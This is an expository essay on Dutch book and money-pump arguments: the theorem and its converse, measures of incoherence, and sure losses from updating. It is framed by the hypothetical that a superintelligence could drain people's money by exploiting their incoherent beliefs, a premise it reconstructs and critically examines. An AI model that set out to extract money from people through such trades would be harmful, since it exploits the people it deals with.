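# Could a superintelligence exploit people whose beliefs are not probabilities? Dutch book and money-pump arguments

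## The claim that a superintelligence could exploit inconsistent beliefs

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss for one side, even though that side found each bet acceptable on its own. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have used such bets to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. A related construction, the money pump, supports similar conclusions about preferences. People's beliefs often seem to break these rules, so some people who think about advanced AI worry that a machine far more intelligent than any human might find the inconsistencies and drain people's money through trades they would willingly make.

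For example, Anna will pay $0.90 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She will also pay $0.90 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not rain. If someone sells her both, she spends $1.80 and gets back $1, because exactly one of the bets will pay. She loses $0.80 whether or not it rains.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Anna pays for the two bets | −$1.80 | −$1.80 |
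| The bet on rain returns | $1.00 | $0 |
| The bet against rain returns | $0 | $1.00 |
| Net result | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |

The numbers come from *The Credence Assumption*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani that uses a different event and criticizes the conclusions people draw from such cases. The seller doesn't need a weather forecast, and each bet looks fair to Anna. If she is 90 percent confident of rain, a $1 bet on rain is worth 0.9 × $1 = $0.90 to her on average, which is what she paid. If she is also 90 percent confident of no rain, $0.90 is a fair price for the other bet too, but buying both guarantees a loss.

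### Credences, betting prices and the axioms

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Anna has a credence of 0.9 in rain and also 0.9 in no rain. A *betting price*, also called a betting quotient, is the price per $1 of payout at which a person will buy or sell a bet on a proposition. Dutch book arguments usually start by assuming that a person's betting price for a proposition equals their credence in it.

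In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the assumption by comparing belief with mass. We assign a mass to a lump of iron by seeing what it balances against on a scale, not by finding a number inside it. Similarly, we could measure someone's credence in rain by offering a bet that pays £1 if it rains and finding the price at which they don't care whether they buy it, sell it or do neither. If their credence is *x*, the bet is worth *x* × £1 + (1 − *x*) × £0 = £*x* on average, so the balancing price should be £*x*. Schwarz eventually rejects this as a definition of credence because real people do not value bets strictly by their average payoff, but it remains the usual starting point.

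The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the probability axioms in a form that comes to this:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A tautology (a statement that is true by logic alone) has a credence of 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Anna's credences cannot satisfy all three axioms. "It will rain or it will not" is a tautology, so by axiom 2 her credence in it must be 1. But rain and no rain exclude each other, so by axiom 3 the same credence must be 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If she keeps 0.9 for rain, her credence in no rain must be 0.1. The two bets would then cost her $1.00 together, which is what the pair returns, so the seller would make nothing.

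Credences or betting prices are *coherent* if they obey the axioms and *incoherent* if they violate them. *Probabilism* is the view that rational credences obey the axioms. The Dutch book theorem, the mathematical result behind this discussion, generalises Anna's case. It states that for any incoherent set of betting prices, there is a Dutch book consisting of bets at those prices. The loss can be much smaller than Anna's. In an exercise from Schwarz, someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. They would pay £1.20 for a pair of bets that together return £1, and so lose £0.20.

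A *sure loss* is a loss in every possible outcome, provided the bets are made and settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that violating the axioms does not by itself guarantee that anyone loses anything. For example, Anna loses no money through her opinions about the weather if nobody offers her the two bets.

A *money pump* is the counterpart of a Dutch book for preferences instead of beliefs. It is a series of trades, each in line with what a person prefers, that leaves them paying for what they could have kept for free. Suppose a man prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. He has an apple. He pays a cent to swap it for a cherry, another cent to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. He has an apple again, but three cents less. The essay *Money pumping* stresses that such a cycle is so dangerous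 in theory because it returns the man to where he began, so the trader can repeat it until the man runs out of cash or his preferences change. A Dutch book has no built-in loop, so once the bets on tomorrow's weather settle, a bookmaker who wants more money from Anna must offer her new bets.

The last term is *superintelligence*. Claire Berlinski, talking to the podcast host Liron Shapira in Shapira's *AI Doom with Claire Berlinski*, describes it as an AI vastly more intelligent than all the human beings now alive. For a sense of what such a gap might be like, the philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, offers humans and chickens. There are many separate cognitive skills, and comparisons can be vague, but across enough of them the human advantage is decisive. (Bales is discussing how to define artificial general intelligence, and settles on something less demanding.)

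### Where the idea came from

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey introduced the idea in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He wrote of "a book being made against you", meaning a set of bets that someone could arrange so that you were certain to lose money. He made the remark in passing, and scholars still disagree about what he wanted it to prove. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea further. He equated degrees of belief with betting prices, and in 1937 he called degrees of belief "incoherent" if they allow a sure loss and "coherent" if they do not.

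The origin of the "Dutch" in "Dutch book" is uncertain. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek mentions seventeenth-century Dutch merchants' reputation for canniness, but regards this explanation as speculation. The name was in print by 1955. Hájek also notes that the bookmaker's role in the philosophical argument differs from that at a racetrack, where the bookmaker posts the odds and the public chooses what to bet on. In the argument, the ordinary person posts the prices and a clever bookmaker chooses which trades to make at them.

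Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, something like believing a statement and its denial, and neither was warning people about swindlers. Hájek's first version of the argument that grew out of their work runs roughly as follows. Your credences match your betting prices. If those prices are incoherent, there is a Dutch book against you, so you are open to losing money to a bookmaker whatever happens. Anyone open to that is irrational, so incoherent credences are irrational. This standard of rationality is an ideal, which Hájek describes as suited to agents who know every logical truth and not to humans. The argument also doesn't require a villain, because a clumsy or kindly bookmaker could sell you the losing combination of bets by accident.

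The argument looks rather weak as practical advice. Schwarz imagines a cunning Dutchman who tricks people who have incoherent beliefs, and then a Frenchman who richly rewards them. Nobody would infer from the Frenchman that we ought to have incoherent beliefs, so it is unclear why the Dutchman should show that we ought not to. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the bookmaker as an imaginary figure who helps us picture the risks in ordinary decisions, and does not suggest that anyone will actually offer these bets.

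### The exploitation argument

The worry about superintelligence treats the bookmaker as a real agent rather than a hypothetical one. Parts of this worry appear in several sources. In a passage that Masrani quotes, the philosopher Elliott Thornley writes that if we do not assign probabilities to hypotheses, "we are vulnerable to getting Dutch-booked", but his claim is about people and doesn't involve AI. Contributors to online forums have suggested that an agent with enough computing power and a good model of someone's reasoning shortcuts could find the bets that would exploit that person, or that a group of smart agents could spread the trades over years so that the victim never noticed. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, a 2024 debate between Shapira, Masrani and Ben Chugg, Shapira imagines a single AI placing well-calibrated bets against all of humanity, though skill at forecasting is different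 from a Dutch book. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro applied this style of reasoning to AIs themselves, arguing that an advanced AI would tend to make itself coherent.

None of these statements contains the argument whole. The version here, the *exploitation argument*, is a reconstruction with five premises.

1. Human beliefs violate the probability axioms.
2. For any beliefs that violate the axioms, there is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person who holds those beliefs, that together lose for certain.
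3. A superintelligence could find that set of bets and offer it.
4. The person would accept every bet in the set, and would go on accepting.
5. The loss would be large, and would be due to the person's incoherence and not to some other disadvantage.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence could take a great deal from people because their beliefs are incoherent.

Premise 1 is a psychological claim, and it could be true in two ways. A person might have a definite credence in everything, but these credences might violate the probability axioms, as Anna's do. Or a person might have no definite credences about many things, and so have no credences about them that could obey the axioms. Thornley's warning concerns people who do not assign probabilities at all, and Masrani declines on principle to put numbers on his beliefs. The distinction matters for what follows because a bookmaker cannot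 trade at a person's prices if the person has none.

Premise 2 combines the Dutch book theorem with an assumption about people. The theorem concerns only betting prices. To apply it to beliefs, we have to assume that people price bets according to their credences and find a bet acceptable when it is fair or favourable by those credences.

Premise 3 treats the bookmaker as a particular agent with abilities and aims. Hájek says that philosophers usually imagine a bookmaker who wants your money and knows your betting prices, but knows no more than you do about how events will turn out. The theorem does not require such an agent, since it asserts only that the bets exist. But a person actually loses money only if some agent works out their prices, notices the inconsistency and is in a position to trade. Anna's inconsistency is easy to see, but others may be hard to find. A person might price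 two long statements differently without realising that they are logically equivalent, and a bookmaker could profit from the difference only after proving the equivalence. Greater computing power would presumably help most in such cases.

Premise 4, the *acceptance premise*, is that a person takes every trade that looks fair or favourable on its own. Many versions of the Dutch book argument require only that the person should find the bets acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some presentations strengthen this to the claim that the person will in fact accept them. The exploitation argument requires this stronger claim, and requires it to hold over time. Anna must pay $0.90 for the bet against rain when she already holds the bet on rain, then make similar trades tomorrow, and keep making them after she has seen that they lose her money. At a loss of $0.80 a round,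 it would take about 1,250 rounds to use up savings of $1,000. A bookmaker could speed this up by raising the stakes. If each bet paid $500, she would spend $900, get $500 back, and lose $400 in a single round.

Premise 5 concerns the cause of a person's losses as well as their size, which depends on the stakes and on how often the person trades. Suppose Anna corrects her prices to $0.90 for the bet on rain and $0.10 for the bet on no rain. These prices are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her by trading the two bets. But a machine that knows tomorrow will be dry can still sell her the bet on rain for $0.90 and keep the money. She loses ten cents more than she did to the Dutch book, though this was not a sure loss, because she would have gained $0.10 if it had rained. Hájek makes the general point that a bookmaker who knows how events will turn out can make you lose money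 in the actual circumstances, but cannot use that knowledge to expose you to a loss in all possible ones. The machine has an *information advantage*, meaning that it knows more than Anna does about how the bet will turn out. Premise 5 excludes such losses because coherent credences would not have protected her from them.

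## The Dutch book theorem and the size of the sure loss

A bet on a proposition *H* with stake *S* and betting price *q* costs *qS* and returns *S* if *H* is true. The buyer gains *S* − *qS* if *H* is true and loses *qS* if it is false, and the seller's results are the reverse. The Dutch book theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that any incoherent set of prices allows a set of such bets that guarantees one side a net loss. The theorem assumes that a person will trade in either direction at the same price. The bookmaker can therefore buy or sell each bet, choose its stake, and make sure the person is on the losing side.

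### A recipe for each axiom

The simplest proof gives the bookmaker one set of instructions per axiom. All the bets here have a stake of $1.

Axiom 1 forbids prices below 0. Someone who sells a bet on rain at a price of −$0.10 pays the bookmaker ten cents to take it, and owes another dollar if it rains. Axiom 2 requires a price of exactly $1 for a bet on a tautology, since such a bet always returns $1. The bookmaker buys the bet if the person's price is lower and sells it if the price is higher.

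| Person's price | Bookmaker's move | Person's result if true | Person's result if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$0.10 for rain | Buys | −$1.10 | −$0.10 |
| $0.95 for a tautology | Buys | −$0.05 | Cannot happen |
| $1.05 for a tautology | Sells | −$0.05 | Cannot happen |

Exploiting a violation of Axiom 3 takes three bets. Suppose a football fan's prices are $0.50 for a bet that the team wins, $0.20 for a bet that it draws, and $0.60 for a bet that it wins or draws. The last price should be $0.70, the sum of the first two. The bookmaker sells the fan the two separate bets and buys the combined one.

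| | Win | Draw | Defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan pays for the separate bets | −$0.70 | −$0.70 | −$0.70 |
| Fan receives for the combined bet | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Separate bets return | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Fan owes on the combined bet | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Net result | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Each bet is fair by the fan's own prices, yet the fan has lost $0.10 before kick-off. The match can't change that, because the fan must pay out anything collected on a separate bet to settle the combined one. If the combined price were $0.80, the bookmaker would reverse all three trades and the fan would again lose $0.10.

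### A conjunction priced above one of its parts

Some inconsistencies are harder to match to an axiom. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019). Joachim is 60 percent confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist ("A and B"), but only 30 percent confident that she is an astrophysicist (A). This is inconsistent, because anyone who is both is an astrophysicist.

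We can find the violated axiom by considering a third proposition, "A and not B". A is true exactly when either "A and B" or "A and not B" is true, and they can't both be true. By axiom 3, Joachim's credence in "A and not B" would have to be 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which axiom 1 forbids. The bookmaker can trade bets on only the two propositions Joachim has prices for, selling him a $1 bet on "A and B" for $0.60 and buying a $1 bet on A from him for $0.30.

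| | A and B | A and not B | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joachim pays for the bet on "A and B" | −$0.60 | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Joachim receives for the bet on A | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| The bet on "A and B" returns | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Joachim owes on the bet on A | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Net result | −$0.30 | −$1.30 | −$0.30 |

He loses at least $0.30 in every outcome, and a dollar more if Sarah is an astrophysicist who is not an activist.

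In Pettigrew's original version the stakes are £100, and Joachim pays £50 for the first bet and receives £40 for the second. He considers both prices better than fair, since he would have paid up to £60 and accepted anything above £30. He expects to make £10 on each bet but is certain to lose at least £10 on the two together. So a bookmaker can offer someone what looks like a bargain on every trade and still profit, provided the person's total expected gain (here £20) is less than the inconsistency in their prices (here £30).

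Pettigrew also notes that every Dutch book against Joachim has him buying a bet on "A and B" and selling one on A. If he were willing to buy bets on A but never to sell them, nobody could make a Dutch book against him, even though his credences would be just as inconsistent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people will sell bets as well as buy them.

### Why an incoherent set of prices always allows a book

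A Dutch book exists for every inconsistent set of prices on a finite number of propositions, though this isn't obvious with hundreds of prices on overlapping propositions. Pettigrew presents a general proof geometrically in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013).

We can plot Joachim's prices for "A and B" and for A as the point (0.6, 0.3). The three ways the world could be are also points, with 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. They are (1, 1) if A and B are both true, (0, 1) if only A is true, and (0, 0) if A is false.

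Coherent prices are weighted averages of these three points, because a probability function gives each possible outcome a weight, and the probability of a proposition is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true. The weighted averages fill the triangle with those three corners. This triangle contains exactly the points where "A and B" costs no more than A, and Joachim's point lies outside it.

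A triangle has no dents, so a straight line can separate it from any point outside. The direction at right angles to that line gives the bookmaker the stakes. The point of the triangle nearest to Joachim's prices is (0.45, 0.45), and the arrow from there to his prices, (0.15, −0.15), is one such direction. A positive number is a stake on a bet that he buys and a negative one is a stake on a bet that he sells. He therefore buys "A and B" and sells A in equal amounts, which is the book above on a smaller scale.

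In symbols, let the person's prices be *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ and the stakes *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, and let *w*ᵢ be 1 if proposition *i* is true and 0 if it is false. The person's net result is

*s*₁(*w*₁ − *q*₁) + … + *s*ₙ(*w*ₙ − *q*ₙ), or *s* · (*w* − *q*) for short.

Let *c* be the coherent point nearest to *q*, and choose the stakes *s* = *q* − *c*. Then

*s* · (*w* − *q*) = *s* · (*w* − *c*) − *s* · *s*.

The first term on the right is never positive. If it were, the arrow from *c* to *w* would point partly towards *q*, and a small step along it would reach a coherent point nearer to *q* than *c* is. That is impossible because *c* is the nearest coherent point to *q*. The second term, *s* · *s*, is the squared distance between *q* and *c*, which is positive whenever the prices are incoherent. So the person loses at least that squared distance in every outcome. For Joachim, the squared distance is 0.15²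 + 0.15² = 0.045, which matches a loss of $0.30 per dollar on stakes of $0.15.

### The converse theorem and its limits

None of this would be a reason to have coherent prices if coherent people were open to Dutch books too. Hájek compares the argument in that case to warning people that they will eventually die if they break some rule, when those who keep it die too. The converse theorem fills this gap by showing that no Dutch book is possible at betting prices that obey the axioms. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955, Kemeny in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* and Lehman in *On confirmation and rational betting*.

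The proof is short and, as *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes, needs only expectations. If the prices are coherent, we can weight the possible outcomes so that each *w*ᵢ averages *q*ᵢ. Each bet then averages zero, so any combination of bets also averages zero and cannot lose in every outcome.

This protection is narrower than it may sound. Suppose Joachim moves to the coherent prices 0.45 and 0.45 and makes the same two trades. He now loses $1 if Sarah is only an astrophysicist and breaks even otherwise, so he cannot win. This isn't a Dutch book, because he doesn't lose in every outcome. His new prices assign zero probability to the outcome in which he loses.

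The converse theorem also needs limits on the bets, and Kemeny and Lehman allow only finitely many. In a lottery with infinitely many tickets and exactly one winner, a person who thinks every ticket equally likely to win must price a $1 bet on each ticket at $0, since any positive price would add up to more than $1 over enough tickets. These prices break none of the three axioms, but if the person sells a bet on every ticket, they are certain to owe $1. Hájek reports the view of Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite book. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve is better off with each extra piece she eats, but she is expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. No bookmaker could place infinitely many bets, so we can set these cases aside without weakening the exploitation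 argument.

The meaning of "sure" matters more. "Nothing is both red and green all over" is a necessary truth, but not a tautology in the simplest kind of logic. A person could price a bet on it at $0.90 without violating axiom 2 as stated, and a bookmaker who bought the bet would gain ten cents whatever happened. We could extend axiom 2 to all necessary truths, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who is less than certain of something known to be true is still, in a sense, open to a sure loss. One remedy is to count a loss as sure only if it does not depend on contingent facts (facts that could have been otherwise).

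That remedy puts ignorance of the weather on one side of the line and ignorance of mathematics on the other. If Anna prices a true but difficult theorem at $0.50, a bookmaker who has proved it can take $0.50 from her for certain. On the extended axiom this loss is due to her incoherence, as premise 5 of the exploitation argument requires, though it looks very much like a loss to someone who simply knows more. (Bets made at different times raise further problems, because someone whose prices are coherent every day can still lose for certain by changing them in the wrong way.)

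### How much the bookmaker can take

If a Dutch book exists, the bookmaker can double the sure loss by doubling every stake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models give, therefore tests only whether one exists. To compare how incoherent two people are, we need to divide the loss by something that grows in proportion to the stakes.

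Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), divided the sure loss by the amount that one side or the other must set aside to cover the bets. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they describe six versions of this measure. The size of a single bet can be its stake, the most the person could lose on it, or the most the bookmaker could lose on it, and the size of a set of bets can be either the sum of these sizes or the largest of them. They remark that the size of the stake is "more a measure of how much the gambler wishes to bet" than of the other party's incoherence. (Their "gambler" makes the book and their "bookie" is the victim, the reverse of the usage here.)

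Schervish and colleagues use the same prices as Schwarz's exercise, 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite. A person who buys both bets at these prices, with stakes of $1 each, loses $0.20 whatever happens. If one stake is at least 1.5 times the other, the person no longer loses in every outcome, so the bookmaker has to keep the stakes fairly even. Equal stakes give the highest rate of loss on all six measures. They work out the first row below, and the other rows follow by the same arithmetic.

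| Size of each bet | Loss ÷ sum of sizes | Loss ÷ largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Its stake | 0.20 ÷ 2.00 = 0.10 | 0.20 ÷ 1.00 = 0.20 |
| Most the person could lose on it | 0.20 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.17 | 0.20 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.33 |
| Most the bookmaker could lose on it | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50 |

The version that divides by total stakes measures how far the person's prices are from coherent ones. If the stakes on all bets, bought and sold, can total at most $1, then the largest sure loss in dollars equals the distance from the person's prices to the nearest coherent prices, where distance is the largest change to any single price. De Bona and Finger (2014) prove this in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* and credit the statistician Robert Nau with similar results in 1981.

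In Joachim's case, stakes of $0.50 on each bet add up to $1 and halve the earlier loss, from $0.30 to $0.15. To become coherent, he has to close the gap of 0.30 between his two prices. The smallest way to do this is to move each price by 0.15, so that both are 0.45, because changing one by less would mean changing the other by more. The distance is therefore also 0.15. For Anna, who priced rain and no rain at 0.90 each, the nearest coherent prices are 0.50 each, so the distance is 0.40. She lost $0.80 on stakes of $2, which is $0.40 per dollar staked.

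The sure loss cannot be greater than the distance. At the nearest coherent prices, no set of bets loses in every outcome. Moving from those prices to the person's own makes each bet worse by at most the distance per dollar staked. So with $1 staked in total, the person loses no more than the distance in at least one outcome. It is harder to show that the bookmaker can always reach this maximum. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves it in a few lines with a minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Dragonevskiy also applied the measure to small language models and found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked, the same rate as Joachim's.

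Suppose the cap instead applies to each bet separately, so that no single stake may exceed $1. De Bona and Finger show that the largest sure loss then equals the smallest total price change that would make the prices coherent. This is $0.30 for Joachim and $0.80 for Anna. They adapted this measure from one by the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed only stakes of exactly $1 or nothing. Under her restriction, some incoherent prices don't allow a sure loss, because the bookmaker cannot balance the bets.

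The choice of cap makes a large difference when a person has many inconsistencies. Suppose Joachim has the same pair of prices for 100 unrelated people. The bookmaker still makes at most $0.15 if the stakes total $1, but makes $30 with $1 on each bet. More inconsistencies of the same size let the bookmaker bet more money at the same rate of profit.

The theorem therefore fixes a loss per dollar staked, and leaves open how many dollars anyone stakes. At Joachim's rate, total stakes of $10 cost him $1.50 and total stakes of $10,000 cost him $1,500. One natural limit is what he owns. Suppose he has $1,000 and must set aside enough to cover the worst result of each bet taken singly. Per dollar of stake, that is $0.60 for the bet he buys and $0.70 for the bet he sells, or $1.30 for the pair. His savings cover about 769 pairs, and his sure loss is about $231. That is a lot of money, though it is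 less than a quarter of what he has, and taking more for certain would require another round of bets. (For books spread over time, *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives a ceiling of the same form, *D*/(1 + *D*) of starting wealth, where *D* measures how far apart two sets of predictions are.)

Konek argues in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that the rate of sure loss is also a poor guide to how badly someone's beliefs serve them. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and his credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. A bookmaker can take $0.30 per dollar staked from him. Adopting the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, would make him immune to Dutch books, but it can also lead him to make worse decisions. Suppose he must choose between an option worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4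 if it lands tails, and an option worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Going by his original credence in heads, he picks the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average given the coin's real chances. With a credence of 0.5 he picks the first, which is worth only 3.8. His incoherence is still a real defect, but he would do better to fix it by keeping 0.2 for heads and raising tails to 0.8.

### Sure gains

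Every bet has two sides, so Joachim can also make a sure gain at the same prices. If he sells the bet on "A and B" for $0.60 and buys the bet on A for $0.30, he gains $1.30 if Sarah is only an astrophysicist and $0.30 otherwise. Hájek calls the argument built on such sure gains the "Czech Book Argument". In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?* (2008) he points out that incoherent prices always allow a sure gain, and that coherent prices never do if every bet is exactly fair. If a possible sure loss is a reason to have coherent credences, a possible sure gain seems to be an equally good reason not to have them. Unlike the special prize that Schwarz's Frenchman offers for incoherent beliefs, this gain comes from ordinary bets at the person's own prices.

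Hájek repairs the argument by changing which bets people accept. The original argument considers only bets that are exactly fair by the person's credences, but someone who accepts a fair bet should also accept a favourable one. Suppose Anna has coherent credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain, and someone offers her the two $1 bets for $0.85 and $0.05. Both prices are below what she considers fair, so she buys both bets for $0.90, is certain to get back $1, and gains $0.10. So once we include favourable bets, coherent people can make sure gains too. Only incoherent people can suffer sure losses, because bets that are fair or favourable by coherent credences have an expected value of zero or more by those credences, and so cannot lose in every outcome.

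I find no similar asymmetry in the bets themselves.

The repair settles what a rational person should accept, but who actually gains still depends on who chooses the direction of the trades. If a coin toss decided whether Joachim bought "A and B" and sold A or did the reverse, he would be as likely to make a sure gain as a sure loss, and his incoherence would cost him nothing on average. A bookmaker who wanted to profit would choose the direction himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers competitive betting, in which both sides try to maximise their gains, and observes that an incoherent person could then make a sure gain only if the bookmaker made a mistake. A superintelligence trying to profit would presumably make few such mistakes, so the mirror-image theorem offers Joachim little protection. A superintelligence that wished him well could use the same calculations to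 give him money.

If the person also has to bet, and the bookmaker chooses the stakes, incoherent prices can lead to bankruptcy, so the person should post coherent ones. Someone who is free to refuse is in a much better position. Even a person who is forced to bet may do best to post prices that differ from their credences. Suppose Anna must post a price on a mathematical statement that she can neither prove nor refute, against a bookmaker who knows the answer. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable given her evidence, but a price of $0.50 guarantees that she loses money. If she posts $0 or $1 instead, she has some chance of losing nothing.

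## Sure losses from changing one's mind and from disagreeing with others

A person whose prices are coherent on each of two days can still face a sure loss against someone who trades with them on both days. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes Pierino, a boy who owns blocks and marbles. Today he values one block as much as three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He trades three marbles for one block now, and in a year he buys the three marbles back for nine blocks. Each trade is fair by his values at the time, but he ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks.

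People can trade bets in the same way, and their prices for bets change whenever their credences do. This is usually harmless, since credences ought to change when people learn something. It is a problem for Pierino because he and the trader both know in advance which way his prices will move.

### A rule for changing one's mind

Carla's credence that a football team's star striker will play in a match is 0.5. She thinks the team has a 0.8 chance of winning if he plays and a 0.2 chance if he doesn't, so her overall credence in a win is 0.5. The 0.8 is her *conditional credence* in a win given that he plays, which equals her credence that he plays and the team wins (0.4) divided by her credence that he plays (0.5).

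*Conditionalization* is the rule that someone who learns E, and nothing more, should set their new credence in H equal to their old credence in H given E. If Carla learns that the striker will play, she should move her credence to 0.8. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

Suppose Carla plans to move her probability of a win only to 0.6 on hearing that the striker will play. Before the team news, the bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on a win for $0.80, with a full refund if the striker is out. The bookmaker also sells her, for $0.10, a bet that pays $0.20 if he plays. If the striker plays, the bookmaker buys back the first bet at her new price of $0.60.

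| | Striker plays | Striker is out |
|---|---|---|
| Carla pays for the bet on a win | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |
| Refund | $0 | $0.80 |
| She sells the bet back | $0.60 | $0 |
| She pays for the bet that he plays | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| That bet returns | $0.20 | $0 |
| Net result | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Carla loses $0.10 before the match starts, and she no longer holds any bet on the result. All three trades are fair by her credences when she makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds the bet with the refund from two ordinary bets, which here are a $1 bet that the striker plays and the team wins, for $0.40, and an $0.80 bet that he is out, also for $0.40. Without the small extra bet, the bookmaker would make $0.20 if the striker played and nothing otherwise. With it, the bookmaker makes $0.10 in both cases.

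Her loss per dollar staked is her credence in E times the gap between her conditional credence and the credence she plans to adopt, or 0.5 × 0.2. If she planned to adopt a credence above 0.8, the bookmaker would reverse every trade. In 1987 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proved a converse, that people who conditionalize are safe from such books.

### What the bookmaker must know in advance

The bookmaker needs to know Carla's rule for changing her mind before the news arrives, because the first trades depend on it. Suppose the bookmaker sells her the bets above and she then moves to 0.9 instead of 0.6. She sells back the bet she bought for $0.80 at $0.90, also collects on the small bet, and ends up $0.20 ahead.

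Van Fraassen made this objection in 1989. A bookmaker can't plan a guaranteed profit from someone who departs from conditionalization without having committed to a particular departure. If Carla has a definite credence that she will follow her plan, the bookmaker can sometimes cover the risk with a side bet that pays if she doesn't, but she needn't have such a credence. The argument therefore shows at most that people should not adopt a fixed plan to update other than by conditionalization, and most people have no fixed plan for each piece of news they might hear.

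A superintelligence might predict Carla's reaction better than she can. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, hold that a loss counts as sure in the relevant sense only if the person could also have foreseen it. They would not count a loss to a bookmaker who can solve computational problems that the person can't, or a loss that depends on a surgeon secretly interfering with the person's brain. On this view, a machine that profits by predicting changes of mind that people can't predict in themselves has an information advantage, which premise 5 of the exploitation argument excludes.

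The possible pieces of evidence must also form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them will turn out true. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that people who conditionalize on overlapping evidence can lose for certain. Suppose a man knows that at least one of two coins landed heads, and thinks the three ways this could happen are equally likely. His credence that both landed heads is 1/3. A friend will now name one coin that landed heads. Whichever coin the friend names, if the man conditionalizes on "that coin landed heads", his credence rises to 1/2. So a bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on two heads from him for $0.33 before the friend speaks, sell it back for $0.50 afterward, and keep $0.17.

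His mistake is subtle. He has learned that his friend *named* the first coin, which is less likely if both coins landed heads, because the friend could then have named the second. If he expects the friend to choose at random between two heads, conditionalizing on the friend's choice keeps his probability of two heads at 1/3, and the bookmaker makes nothing. Outside simple examples, it can be hard to say exactly what someone has learned and what they might have learned instead.

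### How much one change of mind can cost

As with a one-time book, the only limit on Carla's loss is what she can afford to owe. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* derives the exact limit for a single update, using a slightly different book.

First, the bookmaker sells Carla a $1 bet on a win for $0.50, her price today. The bookmaker then pays her $0.40 for a promise to pay back, after the team news, her price for the same bet at that point. She considers this fair because she expects that price to be $0.60 or $0.20 with equal probability. After the news, the bookmaker buys a $1 bet on a win from her at the new price. This payment covers what she owes on the promise, the two bets cancel out, and she has lost $0.10.

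The $0.10 is the difference between her credence today and the average of the credences she expects to have later. In general, *D* is the total variation distance between today's prediction and the expected later one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Under *bounded liability*, a person's wealth must always cover the most they could owe on every contract they have sold, ignoring any offsetting contracts they hold. The largest share of wealth that a bookmaker can then take for certain is *D*/(1 + *D*).

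For Carla this is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. If she has $1,000, the bookmaker can raise the stake to about $909. She loses $91, and her remaining $909 just covers the most she could owe on the last bet she sold. Since *D* is never more than 1, no one can lose more than half of their wealth on a single update under this rule. The bookmaker could take 9 percent of the remainder the next time she planned a similar mistake, and ten rounds in total would leave her with about $386. The result assumes that she accepts every fair trade.

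Someone with a large *D* can still predict well. The researchers also measured how far various statistical models depart from coherence when they update. One or the other of two variants of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, predicted best on seven of eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent, by their measure, as a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate.

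### Expecting to be wrong later

Carla's credence in a win is 0.5 today, but she expects it to average 0.4 after the news. She therefore violates *Reflection*, a principle van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires your credence in a proposition, given that your later credence in it will be *r*, to be *r* as well. Your credence today should therefore equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a Dutch book like Lewis's, but with the event "my later credence will be *r*" in place of E.

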